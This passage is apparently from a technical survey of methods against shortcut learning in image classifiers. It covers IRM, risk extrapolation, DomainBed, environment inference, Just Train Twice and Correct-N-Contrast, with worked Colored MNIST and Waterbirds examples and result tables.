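The objective has two levels, because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, and this makes it hard to train. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1. It replaces the constraint with a penalty and allows only linear classifiers. It then fixes the classifier at the number 1, since the network can absorb any other factor, so Φ outputs the prediction itself:

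min over Φ of Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R^e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero in an environment if scaling all outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there. λ sets how heavily training penalizes any remaining gain from rescaling.

### Colored MNIST by hand

Colored MNIST is the standard test for IRM and an example of the harder case, where the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and those from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green to match its final label, except in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Classifying by digit shape and classifying by colour have the following accuracies.

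| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the digit's shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If we pool the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. No rule based on colour and shape can do better on the pooled data, so ERM favours a classifier that follows colour.

The penalty is easy to compute if we code the labels as +1 and −1 and use the squared loss ½(output − label)², as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) do in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* Suppose a rule outputs +c or −c depending on the colour. The derivative in the penalty is then c² − c·r, where r is twice the rule's accuracy minus 1. For nonzero c, the derivative is zero only at c = 0.6 in the first environment and at c = 0.8 in the second, so no such colour rule makes it zero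 in both. At c = 0.7, halfway between these values, the derivatives are +0.07 and −0.07. If the rule uses shape instead, r is 0.5 in both environments, so the rule that outputs ±0.5 has no penalty.

The shape rule has a loss of 0.375 in each environment, or 0.75 in total. The ERM solution to this simplified problem combines colour and shape and has a total loss of 0.44, with a penalty term of 0.0036. The shape rule has the lower IRMv1 objective only if the penalty weight λ is large, above about 87.

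### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler signal, the loss itself. A classifier that uses an unstable shortcut will usually have different losses in different environments. Their main method, V-REx, minimises

Σ_e R^e + β · (variance of the losses R^e across environments)

In the example, the colour rule with c = 0.7 has losses of 0.325 and 0.185 in the two training environments, and the shape rule has a loss of 0.375 in both. The variance of the losses is 0.0049 for the colour rule and zero for the shape rule, so the V-REx objective is lower for the shape rule once β exceeds about 49, even though that rule has the higher loss in both environments.

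Group DRO would select the colour rule over the shape rule if we used the environments as its groups, because it minimises the loss in the worst environment, which is 0.325 for the colour rule and 0.375 for the shape rule. Group DRO with shortcut labels is different because the images with the wrong colour form their own groups.

A second version, MM-REx, minimises the worst case over weighted sums of the losses, as group DRO does, but allows negative weights. This lets it continue the trend between the training environments instead of only mixing them, which is why the researchers call the method extrapolation. With weights of 2 and −1, the colour rule's loss is 2 × 0.325 − 0.185 = 0.465, exactly its loss in a hypothetical environment where the colour is right only 70% of the time. The shape rule's loss is still 0.375.

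REx can do badly when some environments are inherently harder than others. Suppose one country's photographs are more often too blurred to recognise, and the classifier sensibly gives every blurred picture a 50% chance of being a cow. Its outputs mean the same in both countries, which satisfies IRM, but its loss is higher where more pictures are blurred. REx penalises this difference, which may make the classifier worse on the clear pictures. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and REx did poorly in their synthetic tests with uneven noise.

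REx did better than IRM in variants of Colored MNIST where the mix of digits or colours also differed between environments. In tests of 340 random combinations of settings at each degree of imbalance, IRM never beat chance on the most imbalanced data, and V-REx did so in only 2.0% to 23.7% of runs, depending on the variant.

### The reported results and how the settings were chosen

The following accuracies on Colored MNIST come from Krueger and colleagues, who took the ERM and IRM figures from the original IRM paper.

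| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO over environments | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible with shape only | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, so the network must have memorised some of the images as well as using the colour. IRMv1 and both versions of REx scored about 50 percentage points higher than ERM on the test environment, within 7 points of a network given no colour information.

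However, these gains depended on information from the test environment. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test one. Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Krueger and colleagues reused the IRM settings for REx.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings, 100 runs and the squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the run that best met the IRMv1 objective on the training environments, its test loss was notably higher than that of a predictor that always outputs zero. The penalty can therefore stop the model from using colour, but selecting runs using only the training environments did not find the ones in which it had done so.

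### When the network can fit every image

IRM is designed for shortcuts that add information missing from the core feature. In Waterbirds, where the bird alone determines the label, a representation that keeps the whole image, including the background, already satisfies IRM's constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues recognise that ERM has a good chance of working in such cases, and Krueger and colleagues don't expect IRM to improve on it.

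ERM can still rely on the background there, and IRMv1 doesn't prevent this once the network has memorised the counterexamples. As with Group DRO, the training losses are then all close to zero. Rescaling the outputs would barely reduce them, so IRMv1's gradient penalty is also close to zero. So is V-REx's penalty, the variance of the losses across environments. Both methods therefore need regularisation that prevents a perfect fit.

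### How many environments are enough

Two environments can expose a single binary shortcut such as colour. Real backgrounds have many features, and a combination of them can look stable even if none of them is stable alone. Suppose pictures of cows average 3 for greenness and 1 for brightness in one country, and 1 and 3 in another. Pictures of camels have the same averages with a minus sign, and the random variation is the same everywhere. The sum of the two features then averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries, so a classifier that uses the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. In a third country, where the averages for cows are −3 and 1, the sum is −2 and indicates a camel. If the training data had included this country, no combination of the two features would have looked stable.

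In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a general version of this. In their model, core and shortcut features follow normal distributions around averages that depend on the label, and only the shortcut averages change between environments. The image is a linear mixture of all the features, and the representation is linear too. With d_e shortcut features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer environments and linearly independent shortcut averages, some predictor that uses shortcuts satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss, so IRM selects it. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so more images from the same environments would not help.

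Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for linear models, which requires somewhat more environments. For inputs with d dimensions and a representation of rank r, it requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. With 5 core features and 20 shortcut features, that is 25 environments, compared with 21 for Rosenfeld and colleagues. Few image datasets come from so many sources. Arjovsky and colleagues say their linear theorem is pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in experiments. But Colored MNIST, their main example, has only one shortcut feature.

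For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even a large number of environments may not help. They construct a predictor that ignores the shortcut on images close to the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 shortcut features, under their formula, it can differ from the invariant predictor on only about four in a million training images, so its penalty is tiny. If a new environment is far enough from the training ones, the predictor uses the shortcut on almost all its images. If the correlation has also reversed, nearly all predictions can be wrong. The same construction applies to REx and similar methods.

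This proves that such a solution exists and incurs almost no penalty. Gradient descent may not find it, because the predictor has to switch between two rules depending on how familiar the background is. Kamath and colleagues add that the example relies on training environments that hardly overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. They also prove a result more favourable to IRM. If there are finitely many possible images and the environments vary smoothly in a strict mathematical sense, almost any two different environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant in all of them. This result applies to the full version of IRM and not to IRMv1.

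More recent experiments support the emphasis on diversity. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that both ERM and IRM improved as the environments became more diverse, and that IRM gained more in worst-group accuracy. Invariant methods appeared most brittle when both diversity and data were limited.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

The full version of IRM requires that, for each value of the representation, the average label be the same in every environment. IRMv1 imposes a weaker condition, that rescaling all the outputs together would not lower the loss in any environment. Kamath and colleagues found that this difference matters even in a simplified Colored MNIST where the input is just two bits, one for shape and one for colour.

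They set the label noise to 10% and let the colour be wrong in 20% of images in one training environment and 25% in the other, so shape is now the more reliable feature. The table compares the outputs of IRMv1, for a very large λ, with the true average label when the shape indicates +1. Labels are +1 or −1, and the true averages follow from the noise rates.

| | IRMv1 output | True average, colour 20% wrong | True average, colour 25% wrong |
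|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with shape | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Colour disagrees with shape | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The outputs are too confident when the features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel exactly in both environments, so rescaling the outputs does not help and the penalty is zero. The predictor depends on the colour even more than ERM does, so its loss is higher than ERM's when the colour is wrong 90% of the time.

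| | Colour 20% wrong | Colour 25% wrong | Colour 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Adding more training environments doesn't change this solution as long as the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. The solution harms only the predictors' confidence, not their accuracy. All three give the label that the shape indicates, so they are 90% accurate in every environment.

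With real digits and a neural network, the failure was milder than the theory predicts. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, and was clearly worse only in a network that processed shape and colour separately. The problem doesn't occur in the original Colored MNIST setting, with 25% label noise, where IRMv1 and full IRM have the same solution.

Limited data also cause problems, because sampling noise makes every correlation differ slightly between environments. Kamath and colleagues changed the label noise in three environments from 25% to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similarly small changes to the colours. With a very large penalty weight λ, the solution was then to output zero for every image. The penalty can therefore be too strong as well as too weak, and there is no established way to find a good value without test data.

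Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) makes a small change to the V-REx penalty and derives a rule for choosing the penalty's strength. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reverses IRM's condition. It keeps the average output for a given label the same across environments, whereas IRM keeps the average label for a given output the same. This resembles the conditional penalties of Veitch and colleagues, with environments in place of shortcut values.

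The paper compares the test losses of these methods on two versions of Colored MNIST. On the first, a network that ignored the colour had a loss of 0.58, ERM 1.44, IRMv1 0.69 and the new method 0.64 to 0.66. A classifier that gives each of the two classes a 50% chance for every image also has a loss of 0.69, so IRMv1 had probably learned nothing useful. On the second version, the network that ignored the colour had a loss of 0.24, IRMv1 0.47 at best and the new method 0.29. The new method clearly improved on IRMv1 there, but both datasets are artificial and contain a single shortcut.

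### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had reported that many methods for training on multiple environments improved on ERM, but they had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, built a common test called DomainBed, with nine algorithms and seven image datasets (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They hid one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. For each algorithm and hidden environment they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

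They compared three ways of choosing the settings:

- by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments;
- by accuracy on a training environment left out of training, averaged over all of them;
- by accuracy on images from the test environment, as an upper reference that nobody could use in practice.

They consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings, because every such rule contains an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

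They concluded that carefully tuned ERM performs as well as the best methods. Its average accuracy was also higher than the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, which contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with a previous best of 84.5%. Part of that advantage probably came from the network, since they used ResNet-50 while most earlier work on PACS had used the smaller ResNet-18. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because every algorithm used the same network on a given dataset. Krueger and colleagues later added V-REx to the comparison on four of the datasets, choosing its settings on held-out training images.

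| | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

DomainBed's Colored MNIST result is compatible with the earlier 66.9% for IRM because the two figures measure different things. DomainBed averages over all three choices of hidden environment. When the environment with reversed colours is in the training data, colour predicts the label correctly for only 45% or 50% of the pooled images, so using it would do little to lower ERM's training error. A network that reaches 73% by shape in those two cases and 10% by colour in the third averages 52%. All three methods score almost exactly this, so IRM and V-REx probably relied on colour when the reversed environment was hidden. Settings that suppress colour would have scored worse on held-out training images,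 where colour helps predict the label.

The ties on the other datasets are weaker evidence about shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in Colored MNIST, the environments change what the pictures look like but probably not how image and label are related. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog". The main difficulty is recognising unfamiliar styles, where IRM has no particular advantage. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that IRM is not a general remedy for new conditions, but only its Colored MNIST results directly test shortcut removal.

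ERM has continued to perform well in several later benchmarks, according to Delzer and Bender. For their 2026 comparison of correction methods, they chose Group DRO and last-layer retraining as the established baselines and did not test IRM.

### Finding environments when none are given

Most datasets have no environment labels. Where labels do exist, such as the hospital, the shortcut may not vary with them. In an experiment, researchers can create environments by varying the strength of the shortcut, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does for text, but they need to know what the shortcut is.

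Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, instead infer the environments from the training data. Their method, EIIL, starts with a fixed reference model, usually a network trained with ERM. It gives each training image a probability of belonging to one of two environments and adjusts these probabilities to maximize the reference model's IRM penalty. It then trains a new network on the inferred environments, using IRM or a similar method.

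Colored MNIST shows how inferred environments can expose a shortcut more clearly than the ones that came with the data. If the reference model follows the colour, the split with the largest penalty puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. With the earlier colour rule (c = 0.7), the derivatives in the penalty are then −0.21 and 1.19, compared with ±0.07 in the original environments. The colour is always right in one inferred environment and always wrong in the other, while the shape is right 75% of the time in both.

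In *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), IRMv1 reached a test accuracy of 67.5% on Colored MNIST with the original environments and 68.0% with inferred ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. Matching the original environments without environment labels is still useful.

EIIL fails if the reference model uses the core feature. The first stage then separates the images by whether their shape matches the label, which makes shape look unstable and colour look reliable, so the second stage learns the colour. Creager and colleagues varied the reference model and found that EIIL produced useful environments only when that model relied on the shortcut. Methods that infer groups from a first model's errors depend on a similar assumption.

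Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%. The same images and labels could come from a task where colour is the core feature, with 15% label noise, and shape is the shortcut. A procedure that receives only the images and labels gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. To choose between them, EIIL assumes that ERM relies mainly on the shortcut.

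*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) instead uses additional information about each image, such as the date or place of a photograph. It learns a function that assigns images to environments from this information alone. It also trains a separate classifier for each environment to measure how far the current classifier is from being optimal in all of them. The method trains the assignment function to maximize this gap and the main network to reduce it. Unlike EIIL, it trains both parts together and needs no reference model.

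Lin and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for this to identify the invariant features in a fairly general setting. Broadly, the shortcut's link with the label must vary with the additional information while the core feature's link stays the same. The date of a photograph would be suitable if photographers moved from lakes to forests over the years. It would be unsuitable if the labellers had also changed their definition of a waterbird, because the link between the bird's appearance and the label would then vary too.

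## Contrastive learning with groups inferred from a first model's errors

EIIL uses a network that has already learned the shortcut to sort the training images. It is simpler to look at such a network's mistakes. If a network trained with ERM classifies Waterbirds images mainly by background, most of its mistakes should be counterexamples to the shortcut. Its errors can then replace shortcut labels in the training data, so nobody has to know the shortcut in advance.

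### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the errors in the most direct way:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network with ERM on the same data, but repeat each image in the error set λ_up times.

The best settings were 60 passes with a factor of 100 on Waterbirds, and one pass with a factor of 50 on CelebA. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. The Group DRO figures come from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues.

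| | Shortcut labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% / 97.3% | 47.2% / 95.6% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% |

Across these datasets and two text datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO, although it needed shortcut labels on validation images to choose its settings. That gap may be overstated, because Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM more thoroughly and got it to within two points of Just Train Twice on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

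The error set differs from what we would expect from the simple account. We can work out roughly which images it contained, and each group's share of the repeated data, from the rates that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds.

| | Training images | In the error set | Share of data after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 23% |
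| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 13% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are not counterexamples, probably because waterbirds are only 23% of the data and the first network tends to misclassify them on either background. In the original data, 85% of the images on water and 2% of those on land show a waterbird. Repeating the error set changes these figures to 67% and 56%, so the background becomes a weak predictor of the bird. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set would lower the figure for water to 13%, and a waterbird would then be more likely on land than on water. When Liu and colleagues tried this, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. The weight each group receives matters, but the choice of images within a group hardly does, since replacing every image in the error set with a random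 one from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged at 86.0%.

Keeping the error set fixed also matters. Updating it every 20 passes with the errors of the final network lowered worst-group accuracy to 72.1%, compared with 88.6% for an update every 50 passes. CVaR DRO, a related method that always trains on the images with the highest current loss, reached only 75.9%. This is probably because a counterexample loses its extra weight as soon as the network has learned it, and the network can then forget it.

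*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) instead trains both networks at the same time. The first network's loss gives more weight to images it already classifies well, which makes it rely on the shortcut. The second network's loss weights each image by the first network's share of the two networks' combined loss on that image. On coloured digits whose colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this method raised accuracy on colour-balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%.

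### When errors are a poor guide

If the first network fits every training image, the error set is empty and the second round of training is just ERM again. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) identifies this kind of overfitting as a way Just Train Twice can fail. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues stop training the first network early. On Waterbirds, they tried stopping points between 20 and 100 passes. The final network did well when they stopped the first after 40 to 60 passes, and worse when they stopped it much earlier or later.

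Wrong labels cause a different problem, because the first network can misclassify a mislabelled image just as it does a counterexample. Suppose that 5% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong at random and that the first network used only the background. Its error set would contain 228 correctly labelled counterexamples and 228 ordinary images with wrong labels. Repeating these images about ten times would remove the link between background and label, but it would also raise the share of wrong labels from 5% to 25%. If they were repeated 100 times, as Liu and colleagues chose for the clean data, the most accurate rule for the repeated data would be to predict the bird that doesn't usually appear on that background.

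Nam and colleagues point out that networks learn randomly labelled images late in training, as they do counterexamples, so learning speed does not distinguish the two. The loss they use for their first network comes from research on noisy labels. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) explains that a network trained with this loss fits correctly labelled images quickly and mislabelled ones slowly. It uses the same property to make a network learn which source an X-ray came from instead of whether the patient has pneumonia.

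The harm from label noise depends on how the noise arises. In the example above, the background is matched to the true bird, so a wrong label creates a mismatch between label and background. In the Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, the colour is matched to the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. A network that uses only colour is therefore no more likely to misclassify a mislabelled digit than any other, and shape still predicts the label for 75% of the network's errors. This approach can therefore still work with a noisy core feature, as long as the noise is unrelated to the shortcut's errors.

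Like EIIL, this method needs a first network that relies on the shortcut. When Nam and colleagues made colour the label and the digit the shortcut, ERM reached 99.97% on balanced test data despite a 99% correlation in training. Such a network's errors would give no information about the shortcut, but the network would not need repair either. The difficult cases are networks that use both features and so classify many counterexamples correctly. For this reason, the Waterbirds error set was missing 115 of the 184 landbirds on water.

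### The supervised contrastive loss

Contrastive learning takes one image as the anchor and trains the encoder to place it close to some images, called positives, and far from others, called negatives. This directly controls how the network represents images, whereas repeating images affects their representations only indirectly, by changing how much each one counts in training.

In the version that Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), the positives are all other images in the batch with the anchor's label, and the negatives are the images with other labels. Let zᵢ be the representation of image i, scaled to length 1, and let P(a) be the set of positives for anchor a. With the notation of *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) and the usual measure of similarity, the loss for one anchor is

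L_a = −(1/|P(a)|) Σ_{p in P(a)} log [ exp(z_a·z_p / τ) / Σ_{j ≠ a} exp(z_a·z_j / τ) ]

The product z_a·z_p is 1 if the two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The fraction compares the anchor's similarity to one positive with its similarity to all other images in the batch. As positives move closer to the anchor and negatives move away, the fraction grows and the loss falls. Dividing by |P(a)| prevents anchors with many positives from dominating the loss.

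The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on difficult pairs. At τ = 0.1, a negative with a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor has about 400 times as much influence on the encoder as one with a similarity of 0.2, so negatives already far from the anchor have almost no effect.

### Why the loss alone can reward a shortcut

This formula doesn't identify the core feature, so the result depends on which pairs the encoder compares. In a simplified example from Waterbirds, the anchor is a waterbird on water, the positive is a random waterbird image, and the negative is a random landbird image. One encoder represents only the background, and another represents only the bird. For each encoder, two images have a similarity of 1 if the feature it represents matches and 0 if it doesn't, and τ is 0.5.

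| Positive | Negative | Share of draws | Loss, background only | Loss, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Landbird on land | 90% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | 5% | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | 5% | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | 0.25% | 2.13 | 0.13 |

In 90% of draws, the positive shares the anchor's background and the negative doesn't, so the background is as useful as the bird for telling the two images apart. The average loss is 0.19 for the background encoder and 0.13 for the bird encoder. This small difference favours the bird, but it may not be enough to make the model learn the bird if the background is much easier to extract.

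Contrastive pretraining without labels has a similar weakness. The positive is a second, randomly altered copy of the anchor, and the negatives are other images. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove that, for any given feature, some encoders that minimize this loss keep the feature and others discard it. In their model, every image has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere. With very many negatives, the loss is lowest when both copies of an image have the same representation and the representations of different images are spread out evenly. An encoder can achieve both by outputting any one of the features and discarding the rest.

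They also found that a lower loss can come with a worse representation of harder features. Among 33 encoders trained on pictures with ten possible colours, shapes and textures, those with a lower loss made the colour easier to predict but the shape and texture harder. In pictures with digits placed on top of photographs, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digit and worse recognition of the photographed object.

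If the anchor, its positive and its negatives all have the same value of some feature, every encoder that minimises the loss discards that feature, because it doesn't help distinguish the positive from the negatives. In the experiments, lowering the temperature or favouring negatives similar to the anchor made encoders represent shape and texture better, but colour worse.

Implicit feature modification, which was designed to avoid this trade-off, lowers the anchor's similarity to its positive by a fixed amount and raises its similarity to each negative by the same amount. It averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one, so the encoder needs further features to tell the images apart. Robinson and colleagues, who proposed the method, report less feature suppression and better results on image and medical tasks. The method can keep a core feature in the representation, but it doesn't train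 the encoder to discard the shortcut. Discarding it requires pairs that make the shortcut useless, and choosing those pairs requires some knowledge of the shortcut's value in each image.

### Correct-N-Contrast

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, get this knowledge from a first network. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM, using early stopping or strong weight decay, and record its prediction ŷ for every training image.
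2. Draw an anchor with label y and prediction ŷ.
3. Draw M positives that have the same label as the anchor but a different prediction.
4. Draw N negatives that have a different label from the anchor but the same prediction.
5. Update a new network on these images, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the anchor is a waterbird that the first network classifies correctly, so it is probably on water. The positives are waterbirds that the network classifies as landbirds, so most should be on land. The negatives are landbirds that it classifies as waterbirds, so most should be on water. Nearly every comparison is then like the last row of the table above, where the loss is 2.13 for the background encoder and 0.13 for the bird encoder. Zhang and colleagues also use positives as anchors, which gives more comparisons from the same images.

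The method can use clusters of the first network's representations instead of its predictions, with as many clusters as there are labels. Clustering worked better in the paper's experiments. The first stage correctly identified the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images and gender in 84.0% of CelebA images.

The new network minimises a joint loss,

L = λ L_con + (1 − λ) L_CE

where L_con is the supervised contrastive loss on the selected images and L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over the anchor, positives and negatives. The first term trains only the encoder, while the second trains the whole network. For an anchor that follows the shortcut, all the positives and negatives are suspected counterexamples, so L_CE also sees far more counterexamples than in ordinary training. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from rebalancing.

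### From aligned representations to equal losses

Zhang and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how much worse a network can do on one group than on the label as a whole. For a label y, the alignment loss is the average distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ between the representation of an image x from one group with that label and that of an image x′ from another. If there are more than two such groups, the pair with the largest average counts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

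L_worst(y) − L_avg(y) ≤ B·C₁·L_align(y) + C₂ √(8 log(k/δ) / n)

Here L_worst(y) and L_avg(y) are the worst group's loss and the average loss for label y. B limits the size of the last layer's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. There are k groups with label y, and the smallest has n training images.

The first term reflects the fact that if waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water have nearby representations, a linear last layer gives them similar outputs and therefore similar losses. The second term allows for the difference between the training images and new ones. For waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, with k = 2, n = 56 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.73 C₂, or 73% of the largest possible loss. For blond people in CelebA, where n = 1,387, it is 15%. The bound is therefore nearly uninformative for the group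 that matters most in Waterbirds. The proof also assumes that the network was chosen independently of the training images, although it was fitted to them.

Low alignment loss is not enough for a good classifier either, since an encoder that gives every image the same representation has an alignment loss of zero. The loss is also stricter than necessary, because it includes the distances between gull and duck representations even if neither depends on the background. The conditional MMD penalty would be zero in that case, because it compares whole distributions instead of individual pairs.

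### Results

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and their own version of Colored MNIST, which has five pairs of digits and five colours. Each colour went with one pair of digits in 99.5% of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| | Shortcut labels in training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% |
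| EIIL | No | 72.8% | 77.2% | 81.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.5% | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | No | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% |

Correct-N-Contrast came within 1.4 points of Group DRO on all three datasets without using shortcut labels in training. Its clearest advantage was on CelebA, where it beat Just Train Twice by 7.3 points and the well-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues by 9.1. On Waterbirds, its lead over Just Train Twice shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.8 if we use the score that Liu and colleagues reported for Just Train Twice. On Colored MNIST, its lead of 2.9 points is about as large as the variation between runs.

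Correct-N-Contrast reduced average accuracy from ERM's 97.3% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 89.9% on CelebA. On a text dataset of toxic comments, it had about the same worst-group accuracy as Just Train Twice (68.9% and 69.3%), but its average accuracy was 9.4 points lower. In all three image tasks, the core feature is enough to determine the label, so these results don't show how well the method works when the core feature is noisier than the shortcut.

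### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues changed how they chose the pairs and estimated the mutual information between the background and the representation.

| Choice of pairs | Waterbirds, worst group | Information about background | Alignment loss | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives by label only | 62.3% | 0.484 | 0.69 | 61.5% |
| Negatives with any prediction | 82.2% | 0.160 | 0.62 | 79.2% |
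| Negatives with any label | 86.1% | 0.016 | 0.67 | 75.0% |
| Full method | 88.5% | 0.002 | 0.60 | 88.8% |

When pairs were chosen by label alone, the supervised contrastive loss did no better than ERM on Waterbirds. This fits the earlier example, but choosing pairs by label probably also removes the extra counterexamples from the classification loss. Experiments with the weight λ help separate the two effects. On Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 70.4% at λ = 0.2 and 77.4% at λ = 0.8, so the contrastive term seems to contribute something beyond rebalancing. The smallest reported weight is 0.2, so the effect of the selected images without any contrastive loss remains unknown.

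The table also shows that a lower alignment loss does not always mean better worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, negatives with any label gave a higher alignment loss than negatives with any prediction, but better worst-group accuracy. Replacing the contrastive loss with the alignment loss itself reduced distances to 0.22 but raised the information about the background to 0.327. Worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, slightly above the full method's, while average accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 82.3%. One reason may be that a network can reduce all distances by shrinking its representations and compensate with larger weights in the last layer, which leaves the product in the bound unchanged. Without negatives, this loss also does nothing to keep the two kinds of bird apart.

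Several design choices had sizeable effects on worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Contrastive pretraining usually computes the loss on the output of a small extra network, which is discarded afterwards. Adding such a network lowered worst-group accuracy to 82.4%, perhaps because the extra network could then remove the background information while the encoder kept it. Training the encoder first and the last layer afterwards gave 84.0%. Continuing to train the whole network on the confounded data instead undid the effect of the contrastive training, and the gap between worst-group and average accuracy became similar to that of ERM.

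A test of how much the method depends on the first network used the true colours in Colored MNIST as that network's predictions, then replaced some of them at random.

| Predictions replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 78.4% | 70.2% | 53.8% | 43.6% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 80.6% | 76.5% | 61.3% | 53.2% |

Both methods lost a lot of accuracy, though Correct-N-Contrast lost less. Counterexamples were only 0.5% of these images. If each replacement is equally likely to be any of the five colours, replacing 1% of the predictions creates false counterexamples in about 0.8% of the images, which is more than the real ones. A first stage that is right 95% of the time can therefore be good enough for Waterbirds, where 5% of the images are counterexamples, but much too inaccurate when the correlation is stronger. This test covers only errors in the predictions.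 Mislabelled training images would do further damage through the classification loss.

With the true shortcut labels, Correct-N-Contrast reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, no more than 0.3 points above Group DRO. Its main advantage is therefore that it still works well when the groups are inferred.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an adversary trained to predict the first network's output from the representation. Worst-group accuracy was 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA, below ERM on both. They suspect that the adversary aligned the representations without regard to the label, which is the known weakness of adversarial removal on confounded data. Correct-N-Contrast avoids this because it brings together the representations only of images with the same label.

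### Camera traces in pretrained encoders

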